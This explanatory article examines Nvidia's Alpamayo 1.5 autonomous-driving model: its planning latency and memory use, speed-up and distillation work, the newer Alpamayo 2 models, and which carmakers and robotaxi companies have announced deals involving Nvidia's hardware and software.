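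In *ReactBench-AD*, replacing 1.5's own traces with fixed texts increased the share of hazard scenes without a collision, so errors of the first kind exist. Developers might therefore want to make the path follow the trace more closely. But Yu and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 29% of the traces they examined, and a closer link would also pass more of those mistakes on to the steering. Seo and Joa's guidance method can instead reduce the trace's influence when the trace is likely to be wrong, though the car would first need a way to recognise such a trace.

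## Speed, smaller in-car versions and use by developers

A delay of a few seconds is acceptable when a developer edits a reasoning trace and reruns the model, but it is too long in a moving car. Alpamayo 1 took 704 milliseconds to produce one plan on a workstation graphics card. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 9.8 metres in that time.

The delay after an unexpected event can be almost twice as long. If a child steps into the road just after the program has collected its camera images, the plan it is working on can't take the child into account. The program has to finish that plan and then make another, which takes up to 1.4 seconds, and the car travels nearly 20 metres in that time. A separate emergency braking system could react sooner.

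Nvidia intends the published models to run outside the car. On its August reference page, it calls them "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers are meant to use them to train smaller models, label driving data or check other models, none of which has to happen in real time.

### How long one plan takes

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, timed Alpamayo 1.5 on five computers, first as released and then with their own software to speed it up. The distances in the table are how far a car travels at 50 km/h while the model produces a single path.

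| Computer | As released | Distance | With FlashDrive | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 52 m | 944 ms | 13 m |
| RTX 3090 | 1,892 ms | 26 m | 382 ms | 5.3 m |
| RTX 4090 | 1,307 ms | 18 m | 217 ms | 3.0 m |
| RTX 5090 | 878 ms | 12 m | 184 ms | 2.6 m |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 717 ms | 10 m | 151 ms | 2.1 m |

The first row matters most for driving because Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, belongs to the same chip family as DRIVE AGX Thor, its computer for cars. The RTX PRO 6000 is a large workstation card that carmakers are unlikely to install.

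In their test on German roads, Abouelazm and colleagues measured almost the same delay, 1,878 milliseconds, on an RTX 3090. Their own planner, which has 86 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1.5, took 104 milliseconds on the same card. Its paths were further from the human drivers' but collided slightly less often, in 0.68% of cases compared with 0.87%. These results suggest that a small network can plan respectably, but the difference in collisions is too small to rank the two models reliably, especially since the test used recorded drives in which neither controlled the car.

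Jeon and colleagues timed Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia, in May 2026. Generating one path took about 4 seconds and generating six took 13.3, because the program repeats most of the work for each path. When they had all six paths share one reasoning trace and removed some unnecessary copying, the time for six fell to 4.1 seconds. Sharing the trace raised the prediction error (minADE6) only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres. They expect the same changes to work on Alpamayo 1.5.

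These delays are far longer than the 99 milliseconds Nvidia reported for its 2025 road test. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, generating 40 reasoning tokens took about 70 of those milliseconds, or roughly 570 tokens per second. Li and colleagues measured 56 tokens per second for Alpamayo 1.5 as released, and 327 with all their improvements.

Nvidia doesn't give the size of the model that took 99 milliseconds, but it was probably much smaller than the one developers can download. The paper's experiments include models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which would generate text much faster. It could still have been the larger model if Nvidia's internal software is better than FlashDrive. Either way, developers are unlikely to get 99 milliseconds from the released Alpamayo 1.5.

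AlpaSim scores may not reflect how slowly the model plans. In the test reported in *SIMFORGE D1.5*, the simulator requested a plan for about every tenth of a second of simulated driving and paused the traffic while Alpamayo 1.5 took about 1.7 real seconds to answer. The score therefore measures how the model would drive if it could plan almost instantly. Nvidia's own AlpaSim scores may well have the same limitation.

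### How FlashDrive saves time

On the RTX PRO 6000, Alpamayo 1.5 takes 87 milliseconds to encode the images, 165 to process the whole input, 272 to generate the reasoning trace and 193 to produce the path. FlashDrive shortens all four stages.

Three of the four images from each camera were already in the input a tenth of a second earlier, so FlashDrive reuses the stored results for those images and processes only the newest one. This saves a lot of computation, but the old results no longer fit the new input exactly, so Li and colleagues trained the action expert to handle the difference.

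To generate the reasoning trace faster, a small extra network proposes eight tokens at once. The backbone checks them together and accepts those that match what it would have generated, 5.6 on average. Alpamayo's traces are about 16 tokens long, so three checks are often enough, while the original program needs 16 separate steps.

The action expert's predicted direction changes a lot in the first and last steps of flow matching but very little in the middle. FlashDrive therefore reuses an earlier direction for four of the eight steps in this test. It also stores the backbone's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, a technique called quantization.

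These changes and more efficient use of the graphics card cut the total from 717 to 151 milliseconds. For Alpamayo 1, they cut it from 704 to 155.

On its page for the Alpamayo 1 version, z-lab advertises "no loss in accuracy", but that is true only for a single path, whose average error fell from 1.87 to 1.66 metres. The error of the best of six paths (minADE6) rose from 0.800 to 0.910 metres. For Alpamayo 1.5, the single-path error also fell, from 1.71 to 1.57 metres, while minADE6 rose from 0.767 to 0.844. The faster version's paths may be less varied, which would make the best of six worse even if a typical path is better.

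In 100 AlpaSim scenes, the faster version had a collision rate of 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the original. It also left the road less often (0.32 against 0.41) but drove in the wrong lane more often (0.51 against 0.45). With so few scenes, the safest conclusion is that FlashDrive didn't make the driving much worse. Li and colleagues did not report whether the faster version responds differently to route instructions.

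Even 151 milliseconds is too slow to process every set of images, because the cameras supply a new set every 100 milliseconds. A live system would have to skip some images or start one plan before finishing the last.

Some programs avoid the wait by returning an old plan. In the SIMFORGE test, FlashDrive answered the simulator in about 3 milliseconds because it sent the latest finished plan and kept computing in the background. The plan it sent was therefore based on older images.

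### How much memory the model needs

In its model card, Nvidia asks for a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, most of which holds the model's weights. Roh, Kim and Kim (2026), in *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models*, counted about 11.08 billion parameters in Alpamayo 1, which take up 22.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's figure of 10.5 billion appears to leave out the vision encoder's 0.58 billion.

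Common consumer graphics cards have 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. On a 16-gigabyte card, Windows can move weights back and forth between the card and the computer's main memory, but one prediction took 70 seconds this way. A standard software library reduced this to 14.5 seconds. Roh and colleagues reduced it to about 4 seconds by loading the next layer while the card was still computing the current one, and by keeping the most frequently used layers on the card. This is fast enough for a student to study the model on a home computer.

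The 24 gigabytes are enough for one path but not for six, which take about 31.6 gigabytes in Alpamayo 1.5. FlashDrive's quantization reduces that to 18.3 gigabytes. DRIVE AGX Thor has 64 gigabytes, so in a car, delay would probably be a bigger obstacle than memory, although other software also needs some of the memory.

### Training a smaller model for the car

Distillation is training a small network, the student, to reproduce what a large one, the teacher, does. In its March post, Nvidia names two ways to distill Alpamayo 1.5. The student can learn from the teacher's outputs or from its "features", the numbers inside the network.

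Suppose a recorded car is approaching a parked van, and another car is coming the other way. The training program gives the same images to both networks. For the moment one second ahead, the teacher predicts an acceleration of −1.5 m/s², the student predicts −0.5, and the human driver's value was −1.3. A simple measure of the student's error is

L = (s − t)² + λ(s − h)²

where s, t and h are the values for the student, the teacher and the human, and λ sets how much the human recording counts. With λ = 0.5, L = 1.0² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.32.

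The program then calculates how each of the student's weights affected this error and changes them all slightly to reduce it. The teacher's weights don't change. If the student's next prediction for the scene is −0.6, L falls to 0.81 + 0.245, or about 1.06. The program does the same for all 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, and repeats this over many scenes.

When the student learns from features, developers also train it to match some of the teacher's internal numbers. The two networks usually differ in size, so developers add a small layer that converts, for example, the student's list of 1,024 numbers into a list of 4,096, the same length as the teacher's. They remove this layer after training, and only the student goes into the car.

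The teacher can suggest several reasonable paths for a scene and write a reasoning trace for each. The human recording alone would be a cheaper source of training data, but it contains just one path and no explanation. The teacher can also label video that people have never annotated. Its speed matters little for this work, since at 717 milliseconds per scene, one workstation card could process a million scenes in a little over eight days.

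A student model also learns its teacher's mistakes. Some of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning traces contain false claims, so developers would have to filter them before training. The problem is worse for following instructions. If Alpamayo 1.5 plans nearly the same path for "turn left" and "turn right", a student trained on those paths will learn to ignore the instruction. Developers who want a car that follows instructions would need recordings of drivers carrying out different instructions, or a different teacher.

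Nvidia also suggests using Alpamayo 1.5 to check a smaller model. A program can compare the two models' paths over thousands of recordings and send the scenes with the largest differences to an engineer. This works best when the models are independent. If the smaller one learned from Alpamayo 1.5, both may miss the same cyclist, and the comparison won't flag the scene.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason for the arrangement. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out that Nvidia gives the model away and sells the chips that the smaller versions run on.

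*SIMFORGE D1.5* is a public example of distillation from Alpamayo 1.5. Its developers removed parts of the network in stages and trained what remained to copy the original's driving and reasoning. The smaller model has 7.21 billion parameters, down from 11.08 billion, and uses at most 14.4 gigabytes of memory, down from 22.0. It passed 70 of 94 simulated scenes (74.5%), while the original passed 71 (75.5%).

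But it was only 8% faster, taking 1.56 seconds per plan instead of 1.69 on the same data-centre card. FlashDrive took 1.25 seconds on that card with the full-sized model. This may be because much of the delay comes from steps that must run one after another, which a somewhat smaller network still has to do. Fitting Alpamayo into less memory is easier than making it fast enough for a car, and a student model for real driving would probably have to be much smaller or work differently. The SIMFORGE developers warn against using their model to control a real vehicle.

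### What the download counts show

Nvidia wrote in March 2026 that more than 100,000 researchers and developers had downloaded Alpamayo 1. When it announced the next model at the end of May, Nvidia reported over 400,000 downloads for the whole Alpamayo family. It reported more than 500,000 on 4 August and more than 600,000 on its reference page from the same month.

The download numbers show a lot of interest in the models, but they don't measure how many people used them. A team that installs the model on twenty rented servers may add twenty downloads, and someone who tries it once and deletes it still adds one. The later totals also combine several models, so they don't show how many downloads were of 1.5. Marco Pavone, who directs Nvidia's research on autonomous vehicles, has said that downloads shouldn't count as confirmed production use.

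Published projects are better evidence of use, though there are far fewer of them. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer fine-tuned 1.5 for their instruction tests, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,000 clips so that it could reuse old images. The FlashDrive results warn other developers that training the wrong part of the model can increase its error. Reusing the images without training raised the single-path error from 1.72 to 2.04 metres. Training only the action expert brought it back to 1.73 metres, but training only the backbone raised it to 4.69 metres.

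Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, plans to run Alpamayo 1.5 on its R-Car Gen5 car chips. This would be a notable test because Renesas intends to adapt the model itself, which Nvidia describes as unsuitable for the car. So far, Renesas has published only a placeholder page with no release date or measurements of speed or memory, so the plan doesn't yet show that the model can run in a vehicle.

### What Alpamayo 2 Super changed

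Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super on 31 May 2026 and released its weights on 4 August. The new model takes input from up to seven cameras and adds the rear views and meta-actions that 1.5 lacks. It can also mark on the camera images the objects it mentions, such as a cyclist, so a person can check whether they are there.

The new model is even less suited to running in a car. It has 34 billion parameters, and Nvidia measured its peak memory use with seven cameras at about 70 gigabytes, which is more memory than DRIVE AGX Thor has.

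Alpamayo 2 Super is three times the size of 1.5 but drives only slightly better in Nvidia's tests. Nvidia reports a minADE6 of 0.911 metres for the new model and 0.916 for 1.5. Their AlpaSim scores are 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. Nvidia's sample AlpaSim configuration for the new model uses the same four cameras as 1.5. If Nvidia used that setup for the reported score, the test couldn't show any benefit from the rear cameras. Question answering improved more clearly, from 74.2 to 79.2 on LingoQA. The new model still had difficulty following instructions, although it responded better than 1.5 after fine-tuning.

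Nvidia recommends Alpamayo 1.5 as a cheaper option for development and distillation in data centres. In August, it was also the only model that worked with AlpaGym, Nvidia's system for training in simulation.

Nvidia returned to the speed problem in November with *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), which presents larger models as a foundation for developing ones that fit a car's computer. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *英伟达博客发声*, identifies the new model as Alpamayo 2 Edge and reports a 48.9% improvement in closed-loop performance. That percentage can't be compared with the scores for 1.5 without knowing which model and test it refers to. On 3 December, Nvidia (2026) published a guide to using Alpamayo for robot navigation.

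## Which carmakers and robotaxi companies planned to use it

In the press release that introduced Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia links only one customer, Uber, to the Alpamayo models, and it doesn't specify version 1.5. Nvidia names BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan in the headline, but in connection with DRIVE Hyperion, the reference design for a car's computers and sensors. It doesn't say in the release that any of the four will use Alpamayo.

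### Hardware, finished software or an open model

If a robotaxi brakes too late for a cyclist, who has to find out why depends on which Nvidia product the taxi's maker adopted. If the maker adopted only Hyperion, the driving software comes from the maker or another supplier, and that company's engineers have to look for the fault. If the maker chose DRIVE AV, Nvidia's complete driving software, much of the work falls to Nvidia. If the maker used one of Nvidia's open Alpamayo models to train a smaller network of its own, finding the fault is again mostly the maker's job.

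A company can combine these options. For example, DRIVE AV runs on Hyperion, and a Hyperion customer can also download the open models. In a post about the Mercedes S-Class, Nvidia says the open models help developers build their own driving software, while DRIVE AV contains the same kind of AI, refined further for production cars. A DRIVE AV customer therefore gets software that is related to the open models but probably much changed.

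A company that chose "Alpamayo" in October may have meant software it gets from Nvidia, not the model on Hugging Face. In August, Nvidia said it was a common mistake to think Alpamayo was its self-driving software, but by October it was offering carmakers a product called Alpamayo Stack. On its product page, Nvidia now uses "Alpamayo Open Platform" for the downloadable models, simulator and data, and "Alpamayo Stack" for the complete software in the car. Nvidia describes Alpamayo Stack much as it earlier described DRIVE AV, so the product is probably DRIVE AV under a new name.

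| Company | Product named | Commitment | Date in 2026 | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYD, Geely | DRIVE Hyperion | Develop Level 4 vehicles on it | 16 March | Unclear; Nvidia gave no launch date |
| Nissan | DRIVE Hyperion, with Wayve's software | Develop Level 4 vehicles on it | 16 March | Tokyo taxi pilot with Wayve and Uber planned for late 2026 |
| Isuzu, TIER IV | DRIVE AGX Thor | Develop Level 4 buses | 16 March | Unclear; TIER IV's chief executive named Autoware as the driving software |
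| Grab, Lyft | DRIVE Hyperion | Use it to speed up their robotaxi plans | 16 March | Unclear; Nvidia gave no launch date |
| Hyundai, Kia | DRIVE Hyperion | Level 2 and above in some models; "explore" Level 4 work with Motional | 16 March | Motional offers driverless Uber rides in Las Vegas |
| Uber | DRIVE AV, Hyperion and Alpamayo models | Launch a fleet across 28 cities by 2028 | 16 March | First launches due in the first half of 2027 |
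| JLR, Lucid, Berkeley DeepDrive | Alpamayo | "Showing interest" | 5 January | Lucid is to build Bolt's robotaxis; JLR is in Nvidia's Halos Safe group |
| Bolt | Hyperion and Alpamayo models, later Alpamayo Stack | Develop robotaxi software, then run at least 25,000 Lucid cars | March and 21 October | Data collection in Madrid planned for 2027, if regulators agree |
| Mercedes-Benz | DRIVE AV, later Hyperion, Alpamayo and Halos | Driver assistance in the CLA; development of Levels 3 and 4 | January and 16 October | German approval for city driver assistance expected soon |
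| Volvo Cars | Hyperion, Halos OS and Alpamayo Stack | Develop automated driving for future cars | October | In development |
| Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles | Hyperion | Offer the ID. Buzz AD as a base for self-driving systems | October | Shown in Berlin |
| Einride | Hyperion, Halos, Alpamayo and Cosmos | Develop the next version of its truck-driving software | October | In development |

### The hardware deals

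In the March release, Nvidia describes the BYD, Geely and Nissan vehicles as "level 4-ready". This means that their computers and sensors should be good enough for Level 4 software. Someone still has to supply and test that software, so a Level 4-ready car may never drive itself.

Nissan is the clearest example of a company that uses Nvidia's hardware without its driving model. Its driving software comes from Wayve, a British company that develops its own driving networks. Nvidia notes in its August reference page that Wayve's only role in the Alpamayo material is as the creator of LingoQA, the question-answering test. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that Uber would try out robotaxis in Tokyo with Nissan and Wayve in the second half of the year. Those taxis would also use Wayve's driving software.

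Isuzu's bus project is similar. TIER IV is a Japanese company that develops Autoware, an open-source driving program. Its chief executive, Shinpei Kato, described the bus as "Level 4 transit driven by Autoware", according to EVMagz. Nvidia supplies the Thor chip.

Nvidia (2026) described a deal with Hyundai and Kia in a separate press release on the same day as the Alpamayo 1.5 announcement. Hyundai Motor Group plans to put Nvidia's automated-driving technology into selected cars at "level 2 and above" and will combine data from its cars with Nvidia's AI and driving software, so the deal is broader than a purchase of computers and sensors. The release doesn't mention Alpamayo or specify which driving software Hyundai will get. The driver is still responsible at Level 2, so most of what is firm in the deal concerns driver assistance.

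The robotaxi part is vaguer. In March, Nvidia promised only to "explore" more work with Motional, the robotaxi company that Hyundai controls. Broderick (2026) reports in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional was serving Uber customers in Las Vegas in early December with no driver in the car. Nvidia's promise is poor evidence that an Alpamayo model was driving those cars.

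The ride-hailing companies Grab, from South-East Asia, and Lyft, from America, made the least specific commitments. Nvidia wrote that both were using Hyperion to speed up their work on autonomous vehicles, but gave no number of cars, city or date for either.

Nvidia (2026) added more hardware partners in June, announcing plans for a robotaxi project in Munich later in the year and for Hyperion-based robotaxis in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN. On its August page, Nvidia warns readers not to treat such deals as Alpamayo adoption. It gives the examples of Foxconn, Lucid and VinFast, whose Hyperion deals it announced separately from Alpamayo.

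Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles has left the choice of driving software open. It showed its self-driving van, the ID. Buzz AD, on Hyperion at an Nvidia event in Berlin in October. *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the event, describes the van as a base for different self-driving systems.

### Uber's fleet in 28 cities

Uber's plan is the largest in the March release that involves Alpamayo. Uber and Nvidia want to run a fleet entirely on DRIVE AV, starting in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and growing to 28 cities on four continents by 2028. Nvidia wrote that the fleet would "tap into" its Alpamayo open models. This could mean that every car runs a small model derived from an Alpamayo model, or only that engineers use an Alpamayo model to label recordings in a data centre.

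Uber and Nvidia's joint announcement, *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities* (2026), calls Alpamayo and Hyperion central to the project and sets out three phases for each city. First, cars collect data to help train Alpamayo on local driving. Human operators then lead the launch, and later the cars drive without them.

If Nvidia trains the model further on data from Los Angeles, the taxis there won't use the exact model that developers downloaded in March. They may not use a version of it at all, because Nvidia released the larger Alpamayo 2 Super well before the first planned launch.

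The companies promise a launch in the first half of 2027 but driverless operation across the 28 cities only by 2028, so they could meet the first deadline with operators still in the cars. The second deadline looks much harder. After launching in the first two cities in mid-2027, they would have to add 26 more, or about one every three weeks if "by 2028" means the end of that year and one a week if it means the beginning. They can prepare several cities at the same time, but each still needs its own data collection, a period with operators and, in many places, a permit.

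The Decoder doubted in March whether even the first date would hold. A rough comparison is the robotaxi fleet that Uber announced in the summer of 2025 with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro. *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (Gil, 2026) reports that the three companies began testing without safety drivers on public roads in November 2026, about 16 months after the announcement. They expect to open the service in the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia and Uber allowed nine to fifteen months between their own announcement and their first launch. That seems achievable with operators on board, but launching without them in that time would be faster than the Nuro project.

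Nuro's software drives the cars in the November tests, so the tests are not progress on the Nvidia plan, even though they involve Uber, take place in one of the plan's first two regions, and use a company that Nvidia lists among its hardware partners. In Los Angeles, Uber had planned to introduce self-driving Volkswagen vans in 2026, according to S&P Global. Someone who orders an Uber robotaxi in either region in 2027 may therefore get one that doesn't use Alpamayo. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, speaks of an "increasingly multi-player AV world", and Uber seems to be spreading its risk across many suppliers. It can still offer robotaxis from the others if the Nvidia fleet is late.

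### The companies that showed interest in January

When it launched the Alpamayo family at CES, Nvidia (2026) named the carmakers Lucid and JLR (Jaguar Land Rover), Uber, and the university research group Berkeley DeepDrive as "showing interest". All four supplied quotations for the press release, but most of them promised less than their inclusion in it suggests.

Kai Stepper, who led automated driving at Lucid, praised simulation, rich data and reasoning models in general but did not mention Alpamayo. Thomas Müller of JLR welcomed Nvidia's decision to open the models and said it would help developers and researchers. Sarfraz Maredia of Uber saw new opportunities "for the industry". Wei Zhan, codirector of Berkeley DeepDrive, was the only one to describe a use within their own organisation, saying that access to Alpamayo "will enable us to train at unprecedented scale". All four spoke ten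 weeks before Nvidia announced version 1.5.

On its August page, Nvidia still describes the four organizations on this list as interested parties and adds that interest is different from confirmed production use.

Lucid has since joined two large robotaxi projects that use different companies' software. Its Gravity SUVs for Uber use Nuro's, and its future cars for Bolt are to use Nvidia's. JLR has joined a group around Halos Safe, Nvidia's system for collecting safety evidence from simulations and road tests, but a carmaker could take part in that without using an Alpamayo model.

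### From open models to Alpamayo Stack in Europe

In the March release, Nvidia mentioned the European ride-hailing company Bolt only as a user of Hyperion. Two days later, *Bolt and Nvidia partner on AI foundation for scaling AVs in Europe* (Awan, 2026) reported that Bolt planned to combine data from its ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets with Alpamayo models and several other Nvidia tools. Bolt would search its recordings for useful scenes, rebuild them in simulation and generate variations. Alpamayo would help Bolt's driving software learn faster and adapt to the different habits of European drivers. The finished software would run on Hyperion.

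Bolt's plan is the most detailed by a robotaxi company to use the open models in roughly the way Nvidia recommends. Jevgeni Kabanov, Bolt's head of autonomous driving, endorsed the plan, named the Alpamayo models and said Bolt would keep "full control over our data and technology". The plan doesn't specify a version. Alpamayo 1.5 would have been an obvious choice, since Nvidia had announced it that week, but its licence didn't yet allow commercial use.

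Bolt's plan had changed by the autumn. In September, Bolt and Lucid announced a deal for at least 25,000 self-driving cars in Europe without saying who would supply the driving software. On 21 October, seven months after stressing control over its technology, Bolt chose Alpamayo Stack. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, explains that the two companies will adapt it to European roads and that Bolt also wants to use it in other manufacturers' cars. Bolt may still train open models on its own data, but Nvidia now seems likely to supply most of the driving software.

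The 25,000 figure is a target. The first step, planned for 2027 if regulators approve, is for cars to collect data in Madrid without passengers. Germany and France come next. Bolt hasn't announced which Lucid model it will use in Madrid. The September deal was for cars based on Lucid's new midsize design, and Lucid has postponed the first of those to 2027.

Bolt also has an agreement with the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai and planned first trials for 2026, according to EVMagz.

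Alpamayo's closest link to a car that people can buy is through Mercedes-Benz. In a January headline, EVMagz reported Alpamayo's debut on American roads in the Mercedes CLA. Nvidia says on its DRIVE AV page that the software includes an Alpamayo model and that the CLA is the first car with DRIVE AV. It plans to launch the software's "Level 2++" driving in the United States later in 2026.

But in August Nvidia did not expect the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models until late 2026 or early 2027. Perhaps early CLAs used a different network and Nvidia planned to add the Alpamayo-based one in an update, or perhaps the product page describes the software Nvidia intended to ship. Either way, a drive in an early CLA is not good evidence about any Alpamayo model, and certainly not about 1.5.

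Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October. *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists Level 4 luxury-car services as one of the aims. The companies spoke of highly automated driving "in the next decade", according to *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026). Jörg Burzer, the Mercedes board member for technology, called Nvidia its most important strategic partner in automated driving. Mercedes also expects Germany to approve its city driving assistant soon, 凤凰网 reports. A driver has to supervise that system.

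In October, Volvo Cars chose Alpamayo Stack, a finished product rather than one of the open models, along with Hyperion and the Halos safety software. Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026) describes a plan for future cars that can handle motorways, city traffic and parking. Volvo wants to let drivers look away from the road at first, and later stop paying attention to it altogether.

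Einride, which develops self-driving freight trucks, may be closer to using the open models. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that the company is combining Hyperion with Halos, Alpamayo and Nvidia's Cosmos models for training and validation. An open Alpamayo model would suit that work, though Einride could also be using part of Alpamayo Stack. Potter adds that none of the European projects was a full commercial service yet and most still needed approval.

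### Whether anyone has confirmed using version 1.5

No carmaker or robotaxi company mentioned Alpamayo 1.5 by name in any of these announcements. Bolt's March plan comes closest in timing and content. Renesas, which supplies chips to carmakers, has mentioned the version by name and plans to run it on its own chips.

A company could use 1.5 heavily without anyone outside noticing. For example, a carmaker could use rented servers to distill 1.5 into a small network, then install only that network in the cars it sells. An engineer who copied the software from one of those cars would not find 1.5's weights in it, and couldn't easily tell which model had produced the small network's training examples.

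The licence doesn't require the company to disclose this, because its notice requirement covers copies of the model but not its outputs. A carmaker would have to include a notice only if it put a trimmed-down copy of 1.5 itself in its cars, and that notice might give an outsider a clue. A company that used 1.5 only to check its own driving model for mistakes would leave even less evidence, because nothing from 1.5 would go into the car.

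Developers must log in and accept terms on Hugging Face before downloading the weights, so Nvidia may know more than the public about who has the model, though it wouldn't know how they used it.

The lack of a named user is still weak evidence against widespread commercial use. Nvidia sells the chips that run the smaller models, so it has a strong reason to publicise any carmaker that built its software on 1.5. In August, five months after the release, Nvidia's list of organisations connected with Alpamayo had not changed since January. Secrecy agreements could explain some of this, as could the original licence, which held back commercial work until the summer.

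Companies that start now can choose newer models, including the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia also designed as a teacher. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which Nvidia presented in Berlin, is small enough to run in the car. 凤凰网 describes it as a 2-billion-parameter model for the Thor computer, designed to run ten times a second. The distilled Alpamayo models in the first cars to go on sale may therefore come from a newer teacher than 1.5, and buyers will know which teacher was used only if Nvidia or the carmaker names it.
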